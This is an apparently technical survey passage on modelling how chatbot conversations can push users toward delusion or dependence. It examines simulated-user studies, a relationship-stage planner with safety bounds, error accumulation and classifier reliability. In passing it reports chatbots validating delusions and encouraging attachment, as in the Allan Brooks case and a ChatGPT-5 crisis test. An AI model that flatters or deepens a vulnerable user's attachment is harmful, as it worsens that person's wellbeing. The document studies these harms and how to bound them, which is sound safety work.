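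It isn't obvious whether such errors make chatbots look safer or more dangerous than they are. SIM-VAIL's users press the chatbot harder than most people would, which should raise the number of failures. But if they also state their symptoms more plainly, the chatbot can more easily recognise that something is wrong. Kirgis and colleagues say they did not calibrate their simulated user against real conversations. In one of their tests, the simulated user said it was calling a crisis line, then that it was in an ambulance, then that it had reached the hospital, and it kept chatting throughout. They cite this as a failure by ChatGPT-5, which responded positively, but the user's behaviour is also strange.

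Weilnhammer and colleagues make the usual argument for simulated users, that controlled experiments on these questions would otherwise be unethical and prohibitively laborious. This is a good reason to run simulations, especially to find faults that a developer can then fix, but it doesn't make the simulated users more accurate. The researchers also cite evidence that language models can predict people's survey answers and behaviour. However, those models were given rich data about people, whereas a SIM-VAIL profile is one paragraph long.

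Moore and colleagues replay real conversations, so they don't have to invent the user. But the user can't react to new replies, so the method tests one reply at a time and can't show where a different reply would have led. Researchers could also use real logs to test simulators, by giving a simulated user the first half of a conversation and comparing its next messages with what the person wrote. For delusional conversations, they would have logs from 19 people, all of whom reported harm, so even a simulator that passed this test might poorly represent users who recover.

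## A planner that checks where a relationship with the user could lead

An assistant that plans ahead must model recovery as well as decline, because protective replies are worth sending only if they can bring a user back to a better state. Picano and Nivato (2026) assume in *Sampling Safe Futures* that they can, and build a planner on that assumption. At each exchange, the planner estimates how deeply the user is involved with the assistant and works out where each type of reply could lead. It rejects any reply after which it could no longer keep the risk of harm below a set level. The planner thus combines an estimate of a hidden state, a set of candidate users and a bound on harm.

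The model assigns probabilities to the user's reactions to each reply and has no opponent, unlike Bajcsy and Fisac's game. The planner assumes the worst case only about which candidate the user resembles.

### Five stages and five types of reply

The hidden state is the stage the relationship has reached. The scale of stages comes from Maeda and Buening's work on how harm builds up as people grow closer to a chatbot.

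| Stage | What the user does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Uses the assistant as a tool, while noticing that it seems human-like |
| 1 | Treats it as having an inner life, for example by naming it or asking it personal questions |
| 2 | Gives it a settled role, such as adviser, and adapts to that role |
| 3 | Becomes attached, confides increasingly vulnerable things, and lets the conversations spill into daily life |
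| 4 | Replaces human relationships with the assistant and interprets reality through it |

Stage 4 is the harmful set. A provider could choose a lower threshold, but it would have to be the same for every user.

The scale covers only one kind of harm, so a suicidal person who used the chatbot purely as a search tool would be at stage 0. Allan Brooks met half of the definition of stage 4, because he came to interpret reality through ChatGPT, but it is unclear whether he ever met the other half, because he kept sending screenshots to an old friend.

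The planner chooses a type of reply, and a language model then writes the words. Picano and Nivato group the behaviours listed in two public benchmarks, one of them Spiral-Bench, into five types:

- reinforcing companionship, for example by expressing attachment or discouraging the user from leaving
- validating, which means agreeing with the user
- staying on the task
- challenging the user's claims
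- redirecting the user towards other people, which is the fallback reply

The list runs from the most escalating type to the most protective. The paper rates the first as the most helpful and the last as the least, so an assistant that always redirected would be safe but not very helpful.

Placing all five on one scale is a strong assumption. In the UK trial by Kirk and colleagues, attachment peaked with a moderately warm assistant and was lower with the warmest one. Challenging and redirecting may also help different people, since someone with a false theory needs an argument more than a lonely person does.

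### A separate estimate for each candidate

A second language model checks every message for four cues: whether the user attributes an inner life to the assistant, treats it as a social partner, discloses something vulnerable, or seems to be replacing human relationships. These cues are inconclusive evidence of the stage, because the same cue can appear at several stages.

The planner can't predict exactly how a given user will react, so it keeps a set of candidate users, called the user set. Each candidate has its own transition model and observation model, and the planner keeps a separate state estimate for each. The same message can therefore lead to different estimates for different candidates.

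Suppose there are two candidates, one steady and one susceptible, and that the planner gives each a 10% chance of being attached to the assistant. The user then confides something painful. Steady users confide such things equally often whether or not they are attached, so that estimate stays at 10%. Among susceptible users, 45% of messages from attached people and 20% of messages from others contain such a disclosure. Bayes' rule raises the second estimate to

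0.10 × 0.45 / (0.10 × 0.45 + 0.90 × 0.20) = 20%

The planner never uses the messages to rule out a candidate. Even if a user behaves like the steady candidate for a thousand exchanges, the planner still includes the susceptible one in every worst case. This is more cautious than the driving filter described earlier, which stopped defending against a type of person once that type seemed unlikely. It also means the planner learns about the user's stage but not their temperament.

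The planner receives the user's temperament in advance, as a profile. In the simulations, the profile consists of two numbers, the user's susceptibility and rate of recovery. A real provider would have to estimate both, and the results that Kirk and colleagues reported for reliance were compatible with almost any rate of recovery.

### The safety check by hand

We can work through the check by hand using three stages (tool, attached and displaced) and two types of reply (warm and redirecting). Only the displaced stage is harmful. The table gives made-up probabilities for the user's next stage, in the order tool / attached / displaced.

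| Present stage and reply | Steady candidate | Susceptible candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Tool, warm reply | 80% / 20% / 0% | 60% / 40% / 0% |
| Tool, redirecting reply | 95% / 5% / 0% | 90% / 10% / 0% |
| Attached, warm reply | 5% / 85% / 10% | 5% / 70% / 25% |
| Attached, redirecting reply | 30% / 68% / 2% | 20% / 75% / 5% |

The first step is to keep only the transitions between safe stages. For the susceptible candidate, this leaves one small matrix for each reply, with a row for each present stage and a column for each next stage:

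Warm = [0.60 0.40; 0.05 0.70]

Redirect = [0.90 0.10; 0.20 0.75]

The second row of the warm matrix adds up to only 0.75. The missing 0.25 is the chance that an attached user becomes displaced.

Now suppose the assistant sends a warm reply and then a redirecting one. Multiplying the two matrices in that order gives

Warm × Redirect = [0.62 0.36; 0.185 0.53]

The 0.62 covers the two ways a user can begin and end at the tool stage, by staying there (0.60 × 0.90) or by becoming attached and coming back (0.40 × 0.20). Adding each row gives the chance of avoiding harm throughout, which is 98% for a user who starts at the tool stage and 71.5% for one who starts attached. The planner's estimate for this candidate was 80% tool and 20% attached, so the overall chance is 0.80 × 0.98 + 0.20 × 0.715 = 92.7%.

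The same calculation works for any number of stages and exchanges. If b is the state estimate, M(r) is the safe matrix for reply r, k is the number of replies the planner chooses and L is the safety horizon, then

chance of staying safe = b · M(r₁) · M(r₂) ⋯ M(rₖ) · M(fallback)ᴸ⁻ᵏ · 1

The final **1** is a column of ones, and multiplying by it adds up the remaining chances. After the k chosen replies, the calculation fills the rest of the horizon with fallback replies. In the example, k is 1 and L is 2.

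The planner does this for every candidate and keeps the lowest result.

| Plan | Steady | Susceptible | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm, then redirect | 98.5% | 92.7% | 92.7% |
| Redirect, then redirect | 99.6% | 97.9% | 97.9% |

The designer sets a tolerance, which is the highest acceptable chance of harm within the horizon. With a tolerance of 0.05, a plan must give every candidate at least a 95% chance of staying safe, so only the redirecting reply passes. The warm reply would pass if the steady candidate were the only one, or if the tolerance were 0.10.

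If the fallback reply is weaker, the assistant may have no reply that passes the check. Suppose that redirecting an attached, susceptible user leads to 10% / 78% / 12% instead of 20% / 75% / 5%, and that redirecting one at the tool stage leads to 85% / 15% / 0%. The probability of keeping this candidate safe is then 94.3% for redirecting twice and 89.5% for the warm plan, both below 95%. The planner sends the fallback reply as an emergency measure, even though that reply has just failed the check. Picano and Nivato acknowledge that the method can confine the relationship to safe stages only if at least one available reply is protective.

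An emergency can also arise from uncertainty about the user's current stage. If the estimate for any candidate puts the chance that the user is already at the harmful stage above 5%, no plan can pass at a tolerance of 0.05, however good the fallback is.

### Users who break the assumptions

The matrix calculation gives the exact chance of harm for each candidate. These chances give a correct bound for a real person only if two assumptions hold.

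The first assumption is that the person behaves like one of the candidates, both in how they react to replies and in how their messages reflect their stage. It would fail for someone more susceptible than every candidate. It would also fail if every candidate calms down when redirected, but the person takes a suggestion to call a friend as a rejection and clings harder to the assistant. It could fail for the quiet patients Morrin and colleagues describe, because a lack of cues would look like evidence of an early stage.

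Costello and colleagues found that arguing against a conspiracy theory lowers belief in it, which is some evidence that challenging replies work. Their finding doesn't show that redirecting an attached user to other people loosens the attachment.

The second assumption, the Markov condition, is that the chance of moving to another stage depends only on the present stage, the type of reply and the user's profile. A person who has just come back from stage 4 may relapse more easily than one who has never been there, yet the model treats them alike once they are at the same stage. It also treats the tenth redirecting reply in a row like the first, even though the user may have stopped reading them. The time between messages makes no difference either, as in the influence model fitted to chat logs.

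The second assumption also requires all replies of one type to have the same effect. A language model told to redirect the user might do it so affectionately that the user becomes more attached.

### Choosing among the replies that pass

When several types of reply pass the check, the planner considers how the relationship could develop over the horizon. It discards futures that reach a harmful stage and plans that fail the check. It then weights the remaining futures by how likely they are and how helpful the assistant's replies would be. It adds up the weights of the futures that start with each type of reply and picks the type with the highest total.

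To estimate these shares, Picano and Nivato train a generative flow network, a neural network that produces each option with probability roughly proportional to its weight. With five types of reply and plans of length 2, there are only 25 plans, so a computer could list them all. The network would be more useful for longer plans, since there are 390,625 possible plans of length 8.

### Results in simulation

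In the main simulations, the safety horizon was eight exchanges and each relationship lasted 30 exchanges. The simulated users had low, medium or high susceptibility. One comparison policy imitated deployed chatbots. Another, a one-step shield, sent the most helpful reply it judged safe, without comparing longer futures.

At a tolerance of 0.05 and a planning length of 2, users came to harm in 2.67% of relationships with the planner, 6.33% with the one-step shield and 67.67% with the policy imitating deployed chatbots. Screening out dangerous replies with the one-step shield therefore accounted for about 61 of the 65 percentage points between the imitation policy and the planner, and comparing longer futures accounted for the other 4.

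The difference between the planner and the shield may also be imprecise. The percentages are all multiples of a third of a percent, which would fit sets of 300 relationships. If each set had 300, the planner had 8 harmful outcomes and the shield had 19. The difference would be barely statistically significant, and the planner's true rate could be from about 1% to 5%.

In these simulations, the program drew the user's next stage and cues at random from the model's probabilities and represented each reply only by its assumed effect, so no conversation took place. The planner and the simulated users also shared the same five stages, types of reply and form of equations. The results therefore show that the planner can control the kind of user it was designed for, but not that real users are of that kind. Nor is the 67.67% an estimate of how often real chatbots cause harm.

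### A limit that starts again at every exchange

The one-step shield had a harm rate of 6.33%, above its tolerance of 5%. When Picano and Nivato raised the tolerance to 20%, the harm rate rose to 31.67%. The shield was working as designed in both cases, because the tolerance limits harm over only the next eight exchanges and each relationship lasted 30. At every exchange, the system checked the next eight exchanges again, with a full new allowance of risk.

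Small risks add up even when the assistant is as careful as it can be. Suppose the susceptible user from the hand calculation gets only redirecting replies, with the original, stronger fallback. As long as she has not come to harm, and the assistant learns nothing else about her, her chance of staying safe for the next two exchanges is always at least 97%, so every check at a tolerance of 0.05 passes. But her chance of staying safe for 30 exchanges is only 65%.

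Replanning creates a further gap, because the assistant can keep postponing the protective reply that made its plan acceptable. For a different user, each warm reply might carry a 5% chance of immediate harm and each redirecting reply none. The plan "warm, then redirect" then has a 95% chance of staying safe, so it just passes. An assistant that always sends the most helpful permitted reply sends the warm one. The same plan passes again at the next exchange, so the assistant sends another warm reply. After 30 such exchanges, the chance that this user has come to harm is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 79%, even though every check passed.

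The planner would avoid this trap. If it redirects now, it can send either type of reply next, but if it replies warmly now, it has to redirect next. More of the acceptable futures therefore begin with redirecting, so the planner redirects. This may be one reason why it did better than the one-step shield. But the protection comes from the rule for choosing among permitted replies, and the safety bound does not cover that rule.

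To limit harm over a whole relationship, a designer could give the assistant a risk budget that never refills. A 5% budget spread evenly allows about 0.17% per exchange over 30 exchanges, but only 0.001% over the 5,000 exchanges of Brooks's conversation. In the hand calculation, a single redirecting reply to an attached, susceptible user carries a 5% risk, which would use up the whole budget.

Under the planner's equations, no budget would be enough for a relationship with no fixed end. A protective reply multiplies the chance of moving up a stage by a factor below one but never reduces it to zero, so every simulated user will reach stage 4 if the relationship lasts long enough, even if the assistant always redirects. Permanent safety was possible in the four-state game described earlier because questioning a curious or absorbed user left no chance of harm.

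### Where the planner's numbers come from

Ideally, Picano and Nivato would estimate the transition probabilities from real conversations labeled by stage and type of reply, counting how often each type of reply preceded each change of stage. They know of no public dataset with these labels. Even with them, the counts would make redirecting look harmful if chatbots did it mainly when users seemed to be getting worse.

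The paper instead takes figures from two studies of the logs of 19 people who reported harm. One figure is an escalation ratio of 7.4, which the planner uses for how much a reply raises the chance that the user moves up a stage. But Moore and colleagues reported that ratio for how chatbots responded to users' romantic messages, and the planner needs a measure of how users respond to the chatbot.

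The units also do not match. A caption in the log study describes the ratio as an odds ratio, but the planner's equations multiply probabilities by it. An odds ratio of 7.4 would raise a 10% chance to 45%, whereas multiplying the probability by 7.4 would raise it to 74%.

*The Dynamics of Delusion* uses a nearly identical number, 7.39, but as a chosen reporting threshold rather than an estimate, so it doesn't support the planner's figure either. The closest estimate in the right direction comes from that study's fitted model, in which one endorsing reply multiplied the odds of an endorsing message from the user by about 1.7.

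A higher ratio can also make protective replies look more effective, because the planner uses one scale of pressure for all types of reply. Setting the ratio too high is therefore not necessarily cautious. Suppose a neutral reply carries a 2% chance of escalation, and reinforcing and redirecting replies lie equally far from it on opposite sides of the scale.

| Ratio | Reinforcing reply | Neutral reply | Redirecting reply |
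|---|---|---|---|
| 7.4 | 14.8% | 2% | 0.3% |
| 1.7 | 3.4% | 2% | 1.2% |

With the lower ratio, ordinary chatbots are less dangerous, but the fallback leaves about four times as much risk. Both changes would shrink the planner's advantage, and a check that relied on the higher ratio would approve replies after which the fallback could not protect the user well enough.

The second borrowed figure is a persistence of eight turns, but the eight in *The Dynamics of Delusion* is not a measure of how long a message's effect lasts. The paper estimates half-lives of about 0.5 to 2.5 turns for the four kinds of influence. The chatbot's influence on the user has a half-life of 0.8 turns, so less than 0.1% of a single chatbot message's influence remains after eight of the user's messages.

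The figure of eight messages comes from the accumulated influence of all the chatbot's earlier messages. The level of that influence at one point in a conversation was still detectably correlated with its level eight messages later. This can happen even if each message's influence fades at once, as long as the chatbot keeps sending similar messages. The figure also depends on the amount of data, since larger samples make weaker correlations detectable over longer gaps. Using it as the lifetime of a single reply's effect would greatly overstate how long influence lasts in the fitted model.

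The observation model is based on data from language models, not people. One language model wrote 1,500 messages from descriptions of a user profile and a stage, 100 for each combination of three profiles and five stages. Three other small language models then looked for the four cues in the messages, and Picano and Nivato fitted curves relating each cue to the stage.

As a check, another language model tried to guess the stage behind a sample of the messages. It was right 45% of the time and within one stage 83% of the time, compared with 20% and 52% for random guessing. The paper notes that systems in a 2019 competition to judge suicide risk from real Reddit posts reached accuracies of 38% to 59% on a four-level scale. So 45% is respectable for such a task, but it measures how well one language model can recover the instructions given to another. Real users at stage 3 might write quite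 differently from a language model imitating them.

### Tracking a user without predicting change

*Care-Conditioned Neuromodulation for Autonomy-Preserving Supportive Dialogue Agents* (Manir and Oates, 2026) presents a system that also bases its replies on a description of the user but doesn't predict how the user will change. The description covers goals, boundaries, preferences, vulnerability, commitments and sources of stress. A small network takes this description, the conversation and a memory of earlier exchanges, and produces a "care signal" between 0 and 1. A higher signal makes the language model vary its wording less in one of five candidate replies. Four classifiers score all five for support of the user's autonomy, risk of dependency, risk of coercion and general supportiveness, and the system sends the reply with the best weighted total.

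On 200 synthetic test conversations, this system averaged 0.41 on the combined score, compared with 0.16 for the same language model with ordinary fine-tuning. About 80% of the gain came from lower coercion scores. The dependency score barely fell, from 2.33 to 2.30. The system picks the reply that its classifiers score highest, and the same classifiers graded the test, which biases the comparison in its favour. The only human annotator preferred the new system's reply in 14 of 24 cases, and choosing at random would give a result at least that high more than a quarter of the time.

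Because the system has no transition model, it can't calculate how a series of replies with low dependency scores would affect someone over a month. It would treat two people with the same description alike, even if only one of them recovered fully between conversations.

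## When the bounds stop saying anything

A designer can use a transition model to calculate a bound on where a month of replies might lead a user. The calculation always produces a number, but the bound can be too loose to rule anything out. How soon it becomes that loose depends on the hidden state, the source of the parameters and the number of exchanges the bound has to cover. The table compares the main models on these points.

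| Model | Hidden state | Source of parameters | Kind of bound | Horizon | Test on real users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case game | The user's beliefs and intentions | Limits set by the designer | Worst case | Unlimited | None |
| Fatigue (SAFTE) | Capacity for mental work | Sleep-deprivation experiments | None, only a score | A work schedule | Records of 1,400 railroad accidents |
| Trust in a robot arm | Trust, from 1 to 7 | 222 online participants | None, only an expected score | Five objects | 221 new participants |
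| Ideal Bayesian user | Belief in one false claim | Chosen for plausibility | Simulated rate of harm | 100 exchanges | None |
| Mutual influence | Running totals of delusional messages | Logs of 19 people who reported harm | None in the paper; a ceiling of 74% follows for an average user | The next message | Fitted to those 19 people only |
| Simulated patients (SIM-VAIL) | None, only a written persona | 30 written profiles | Count of harmful replies | Up to 10 exchanges | None; doctors rated messages |
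| Relationship planner | Stage, from 0 to 4 | Two borrowed figures, synthetic messages and assumptions | Chance of harm for the worst candidate | 8 exchanges, renewed each time | Cue detection only |

The models of fatigue and trust performed fairly well with real people but give no bound on harm. The game and the planner do give a bound, but nobody has tested either with real users. *Shielded Trajectory Sampling for Personalized Relational Safety in Conversational AI* comes closest, testing how well its planner's four cues are detected in 177 real messages to ChatGPT. Language models supplied the labels treated as correct, and the researchers left out the uncertain ones, so the difficult cases are largely missing.

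### Errors that grow with each exchange

Suppose two users in slightly different states receive the same reply. The growth factor L is the most by which one exchange can multiply the difference between them. In the invented model of dependence, L is simply the persistence. The same factor applies to the gap between a real user's state and the model's prediction. If the model also makes a new error of at most e at each exchange, the gap E satisfies

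E(t+1) ≤ L·E(t) + e

Starting with no gap and adding up the errors gives

E(t) ≤ e + eL + eL² + … + eLᵗ⁻¹ = e(Lᵗ − 1)/(L − 1)

or e·t if L is exactly 1. Every error enters once, and L then shrinks or magnifies it at each later exchange. The table shows the result for a state on a scale from 0 to 1, with an error of 0.01 per exchange.

| Growth factor L | Largest error after 25 exchanges | Largest error after 100 | Exchange at which the bound reaches 1 |
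|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.14 | 0.20 | never |
| 0.99 | 0.22 | 0.63 | never |
| 1.00 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 100 |
| 1.01 | 0.28 | 1.70 | 70 |
| 1.05 | 0.48 | 26.1 | 37 |

With L = 1.05, the formula is still correct, but its bound is uninformative from exchange 37 onward because it exceeds 1, the top of the scale. By exchange 100 it reaches 26. Lowering the bound at exchange 100 to 0.2 would require reducing the error per exchange from 0.01 to about 0.00008, which is less than a hundredth of a point on a questionnaire scored from 0 to 100.

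Ghosh and colleagues' model of fading belief shows how a factor above 1 can arise. With their recovery rate at 0.5 and flattery at 1.1, a belief of 50% is unstable, and a small difference in log-odds between two users near it grows by about 10% per unit of time. Once users settle at a resting point, small differences shrink. A single L must cover the whole scale, so the unstable region determines its value even for users far from it. A modeller could use a different factor for each region, but would need to know which region the user was in.

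The error e is no easier to establish, because it has to cover every state, reply and user within the scope of the bound. Fitting a model shows only how well it does on average in the situations in the data. Two models can agree with all the available data and still make very different predictions. For example, the reliance scores from Kirk and colleagues' UK trial were consistent with year-end forecasts ranging from 10 to 56 points.

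### Small risks over thousands of exchanges

If each exchange carries an independent risk p of harm, the chance of harm within t exchanges is 1 − (1 − p)ᵗ. When p is 0.001, that chance is 2% over 20 exchanges and 99.3% over 5,000, roughly the length of Allan Brooks's conversation.

Keeping the total risk to 5% would require a risk of about 0.001% per exchange, as calculated earlier for a fixed risk budget. Showing that the risk is this low at 95% confidence would take about 292,000 independent exchanges with no harm.

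The 99.3% figure assumes that every user faces the same risk. Suppose instead that one user in a hundred faces a 10% risk at every exchange and the others face none. The average risk at the first exchange is again 0.001, but after 5,000 exchanges only 1% of users have come to harm. The same measured risk per exchange can therefore lead to very different totals, and a developer who doesn't know how risk varies between users has to allow for the highest total.

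Errors in the transition probabilities accumulate too. Let ε be the largest possible error in the model's probability for any set of next states. Over t exchanges, the model's estimate of the chance of harm under a given plan can then be off by up to t × ε. With ε = 0.01, this limit reaches 100 percentage points after 100 exchanges, so it rules nothing out. A slightly tighter limit, 1 − (1 − ε)ᵗ, gives 63 percentage points, which is hardly more useful.

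A short horizon limits how much the bound weakens. The relationship planner looks eight exchanges ahead, so an ε of 0.01 raises the certified risk from 5% to at most 13%. This bound is much weaker but still informative.

Even this accuracy would take a lot of data. The planner assumes that a neutral reply has a 6% chance of moving the user up a stage, before any adjustment for susceptibility. According to *Shielded Trajectory Sampling for Personalized Relational Safety in Conversational AI*, the literature doesn't report this probability, so the researchers had to choose a value. Estimating a probability near 6% to within one percentage point takes about 2,200 independent observations. The planner has 60 combinations of safe stage (four), reply type (five) and user profile (three). Estimating the probability separately for each combination would take about 130,000 exchanges, with the user's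 stage reliably labeled before and after each one.

### Repeatable scores and valid ones

All these calculations start from an estimate of the user's present state, which a language model would probably have to infer from what the user writes or says.

Krzemińska, Butkiewicz and Komkowska (2026), in *Can We Trust AI-Inferred User States?*, tested whether language models give consistent answers. They used recordings and transcripts of 15 call-centre conversations, divided into 552 segments. GPT-4o audio, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash each processed every segment four times. The researchers compared 213 measures of such things as emotional tone, engagement and style of thinking. The calls were the same in every run, so any variation came from the models.

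To measure repeatability, the researchers used the intraclass correlation. For a single score, with four runs per segment, it is

ICC = (B − W)/(B + 3W)

where B reflects how much the scores vary between segments and W how much they vary between runs on the same segment. The result is 1 if all four runs always agree. It is near 0 if scores for the same segment differ as much as scores for different segments.

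Only 31 of the 213 measures (14.6%) reached 0.9, the study's standard for excellent repeatability, in all three models, and only nine of those had nearly the same values in every model. Averaging the four runs raised the number of repeatable measures to 89, of which 19 had nearly the same values in every model. Averaging made each model's results more repeatable, but most of the repeatable measures still differed between models.

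Measures that count something, such as the length of an utterance, were more repeatable than measures that require interpretation. Of the roughly 60 measures of emotional tone, which are the closest to distress, three had excellent repeatability with Gemini 2.0 Flash and four with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The newer model was more repeatable overall, but only four personalisation measures were excellent with it, while most were with the older model. A provider that upgrades its model can therefore lose a measure it relied on.

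The study is small, and all three models date from 2025 or earlier. Newer models may well be more consistent. But a measure must be valid as well as repeatable, meaning that it measures what it is supposed to. Counting exclamation marks, for example, would be a perfectly repeatable but poor way to measure distress. Krzemińska and colleagues did not test validity, partly because they don't regard human judgements of such states as a stable reference.

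Poor repeatability limits validity because, under the usual assumptions about random error, a score's correlation with the true state can't exceed the square root of the score's repeatability. Repeatability for emotional tone averaged 0.45 with Gemini 2.5 Flash, so a typical measure of this kind could correlate with real distress at 0.67 at most.

A classifier that repeats its mistakes can be more misleading than one that makes them at random. Suppose one user in 1,000 is in distress, and a classifier flags 90% of messages from distressed users and 5% of messages from others. Each flag multiplies the odds of distress by 18. One flag raises the estimate to 1.8%, and three raise it to 85%. The calculation is correct if false flags occur independently. But a classifier that misreads someone's dark sense of humour will probably misread it every time, so the second and third flags add little information.

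The opposite mistake is more dangerous. Each message without a flag divides the estimated odds of distress by 9.5. If a distressed person writes in a flat, guarded way that raises no flags, those odds keep falling and the bound tightens, even though the person is no better.

Uncertainty remains even when the observation model is roughly right. In simulations, the stage the planner rated most likely was wrong in 44% of exchanges. It would have been wrong in about 66% if the planner had used only the latest message, so tracking the conversation helped. The planner's bound allows for this uncertainty, but not for a person whose cues fit none of its candidates.

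### Conversations with no fixed end

There is no general way to determine how safe an assistant could be over an unlimited horizon, even with a perfect model of the user. Madani, Hanks and Condon (1999) proved in *On the Undecidability of Probabilistic Planning and Infinite-Horizon Partially Observable Markov Decision Problems* that no algorithm can correctly decide for every model whether a planner with only uncertain signs of the state has a plan whose chance of success exceeds a given threshold. The result also applies when success means avoiding certain states forever.

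The proof builds on a result about probabilistic finite automata. These are abstract machines that read a string of symbols and move at random between a finite number of states, with probabilities that depend on the symbol. No algorithm can determine in every case whether some string will bring such a machine to a chosen state with probability above a given threshold. The same problem arises when an assistant learns nothing from its user's messages, with its replies taking the place of the symbols.

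A computer could try every plan with one reply, then every plan with two, and so on. This search will eventually find a good enough plan if one exists. If none exists, it may run forever, because failure at every length so far doesn't rule out a longer plan that works. The number of hidden states is finite, but the state estimate consists of probabilities and can take infinitely many values, so the search may never return to a situation it has already dealt with.

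Settling for an approximate answer doesn't generally help. The journal version, *On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems* (Madani, Hanks and Condon, 2003), extends the result to approximations when the objective is undiscounted. With discounting, distant exchanges count for so little that a computation can leave them out, but a designer who discounts also leaves out distant harm, as ReGuard's discount showed.

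A fixed horizon makes the problem solvable, at least in principle, because it makes the number of plans finite. That number can still be enormous. The relationship planner has five types of reply, and its four yes-or-no cues allow 16 different observations. If each reply may depend on the cues so far, there are about 763 billion plans for two replies. For three replies, the number of plans has 191 digits. Better algorithms don't list every plan, and the relationship planner considers only sequences of replies fixed in advance, which leaves 25 plans for two replies.

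The theorem rules out a method that finds the best plan for every model, but a particular model may be easy. If the assistant instead follows a simple fixed rule, such as always redirecting the user, its long-run risk is routine to calculate, and for the relationship planner's model it is 100%. One can also work out whether an assistant can rule out harm completely, because this depends only on which states the user might be in, and five stages give just 31 possible combinations. Undecidability limits general-purpose tools, but for the models in this field, wrong parameters and accumulated risk are likely to cause problems much sooner.

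### Who belongs in the user set

A wider user set protects more people but permits fewer replies. The relationship planner has three candidates for each user profile, with parameters up to 25% above or below the profile's own. In the profile for a highly susceptible user, the chance of moving up a stage after a neutral reply is 9.6%, so no candidate's chance can exceed 12%. The bound does not apply to such a user if their real chance is 15%.

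The 25% range is also an assumption, and the model fitted to chat logs suggests it may be too narrow. In that model, the strength of the chatbot's influence varies so much between users that a band of 25% either side of the average covers only about 39% of them, if the strength follows a bell curve. The comparison is rough because the two models measure different things, but a provider that couldn't tell its users apart and put such a band around the average might leave out most of them.

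A hypothetical example shows what happens as the set widens. Suppose the chance of harm is 2% after a warm reply, 0.5% after one that sticks to the task, and 0.2% after a redirecting one, and that a user's susceptibility multiplies all three. The assistant plans one reply followed by seven redirecting ones, and the chance of harm over all eight must not exceed 5%.

| Susceptibility of the worst candidate | Risk with a warm reply first | With a task reply first | With redirecting throughout | Replies that pass |
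|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.4% | 1.9% | 1.6% | all |
| 2 | 6.7% | 3.7% | 3.2% | task, redirecting |
| 3 | 9.9% | 5.6% | 4.7% | redirecting only |
| 4 | 13.0% | 7.4% | 6.2% | none |

If the worst candidate has a susceptibility of 3, the assistant would tell a user who asked for help with a spreadsheet to talk to their friends. This would happen even if the user's own susceptibility was 1, because the worst candidate determines the replies for everyone. If the worst candidate has a susceptibility of 4, that fallback also fails, and the assistant has no reply it can certify.

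The planner's simulations show the same conflict. A rule that always chose the safest plan caused no observed harm, but its replies averaged about 0.25 in helpfulness, the value assigned to the fallback. The planner averaged 0.67, with harm in 2.67% of relationships. No reply passed its check in 5.1% of exchanges, compared with 20.7% for the one-step shield, which had the same user set and tolerance. Looking further ahead evidently kept more users at stages where some reply could still pass.

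### Harm that starts outside the conversation

In Bajcsy and Fisac's equations, a person's hidden state changes with what the assistant writes and with what the person observes in the outside world. People lose jobs, fall ill and quarrel with their families, and a worst-case bound has to allow for the worst of these events. If for every reply u the model allows some outside event w that puts the next state f(x, u, w) in the harmful set, no policy can guarantee safety when the person starts in state x.

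Several smaller events can have the same effect. In the invented model of dependence, if the assistant always gives the fallback reply and each disturbance adds at most 0.02, dependence stays below 0.4 for the user with a persistence of 0.95. If a disturbance can add 0.06, the bound rises to 1.2, and the user can come to harm at exchange 35 even though the assistant has never encouraged dependence.

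A designer can restore the guarantee by assuming smaller disturbances, but the guarantee then no longer covers people going through a bereavement or a breakdown, when they may turn to the assistant most. If the model keeps large disturbances, every policy gets the same result, so the bound can't help anyone choose between a careful assistant and a reckless one.

A probability bound has a similar limit. If 2% of a group would become severely depressed within a year even without a chatbot, and the assistant can't prevent these cases, no design can bring the rate below 2%.

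### Comparing with life without the assistant

A relative bound limits the extra harm that the assistant causes. The designer compares the user's state with the state the same person would have reached without the assistant, or with only fallback replies. In the model of dependence, let d be the difference between the two. If the same events happen in both cases, the disturbances cancel and

d(t+1) = a·d(t) + 0.05·u(t)

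If persistence is 0.95 and u is at most 0.2, the difference never exceeds 0.2, however bad the events are. A relative bound can therefore distinguish a careful assistant from a reckless one when an absolute bound can't.

The disturbances cancel exactly only because this model adds them to the effect of the reply. If grief makes a person more susceptible to flattery, the difference depends on those outside events too. The assistant may also change which events happen. If someone neglects his work because of a chatbot and loses his job, a comparison that counts the dismissal as an outside event leaves out part of the harm.

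Nobody can observe the same person both with and without the assistant, so the evidence has to come from comparing groups, as randomised trials do. Suppose 5% of people come to harm in each group. The assistant may have made no difference to anyone, or it may have harmed 5% of users, who would otherwise have been well, and protected a different 5%. Both cases give the same trial result, so a relative bound on the group average can't rule out either of them or anything in between.

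The choice of baseline also matters, as it did in the companion trials. And a provider could satisfy a relative bound by leaving a suicidal user no worse off than before, which most people would consider too low a standard.

### Measuring the user again

Instead of predicting a whole conversation, an assistant could predict h exchanges ahead and then measure the user's state afresh. If each measurement is accurate to within m, the error before the next one is at most

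Lʰm + e(Lʰ − 1)/(L − 1)

With L = 1.05, e = 0.01, m = 0.05 and a measurement every ten exchanges, the error never exceeds 0.21. Without the measurements, the bound was 26 after 100 exchanges. If the measurement is accurate only to within 0.15 (m = 0.15), the largest error is 0.37.

Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing POMDPs*, show how much exact measurement would help over unlimited horizons. In the models they study, whenever the system enters a state, the planner has some chance of learning exactly which state it is. The planner's uncertainty therefore disappears from time to time, and a long enough finite horizon approximates an unlimited one well. They prove that an algorithm can calculate the best achievable probability to any accuracy, although the time it needs may grow exponentially with the size of the model. A questionnaire would not meet their condition, because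 it gives only a noisy indication of distress or dependence.

Frequent measurement would also burden users. Brooks exchanged about 240 messages a day with ChatGPT, so a check every ten exchanges would have meant 24 questionnaires a day. People would start to click through them, and those who wanted to keep talking might learn which answers let them continue. Passive signs such as the time of day or the length of a session require no effort from the user, but their validity would need testing too.

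Measurement corrects the estimate, but the risk still adds up from one check to the next. A check can also come too late, as it would for the convinced user in the four-state game, because no reply could protect that user with certainty.

### Ruling out candidates during a conversation

A bound that covers a wide set of users could be tighter if the assistant could learn which candidate it was dealing with. Suppose there are two candidates, steady and susceptible, and the assistant rules out the susceptible one once the user's messages are 100 times as likely under the steady model as under the susceptible one. By Ville's inequality, the chance that the assistant ever wrongly rules out a susceptible user is at most 1%, however long the conversation lasts. The designer can account for this error by adding that 1% to the bound.

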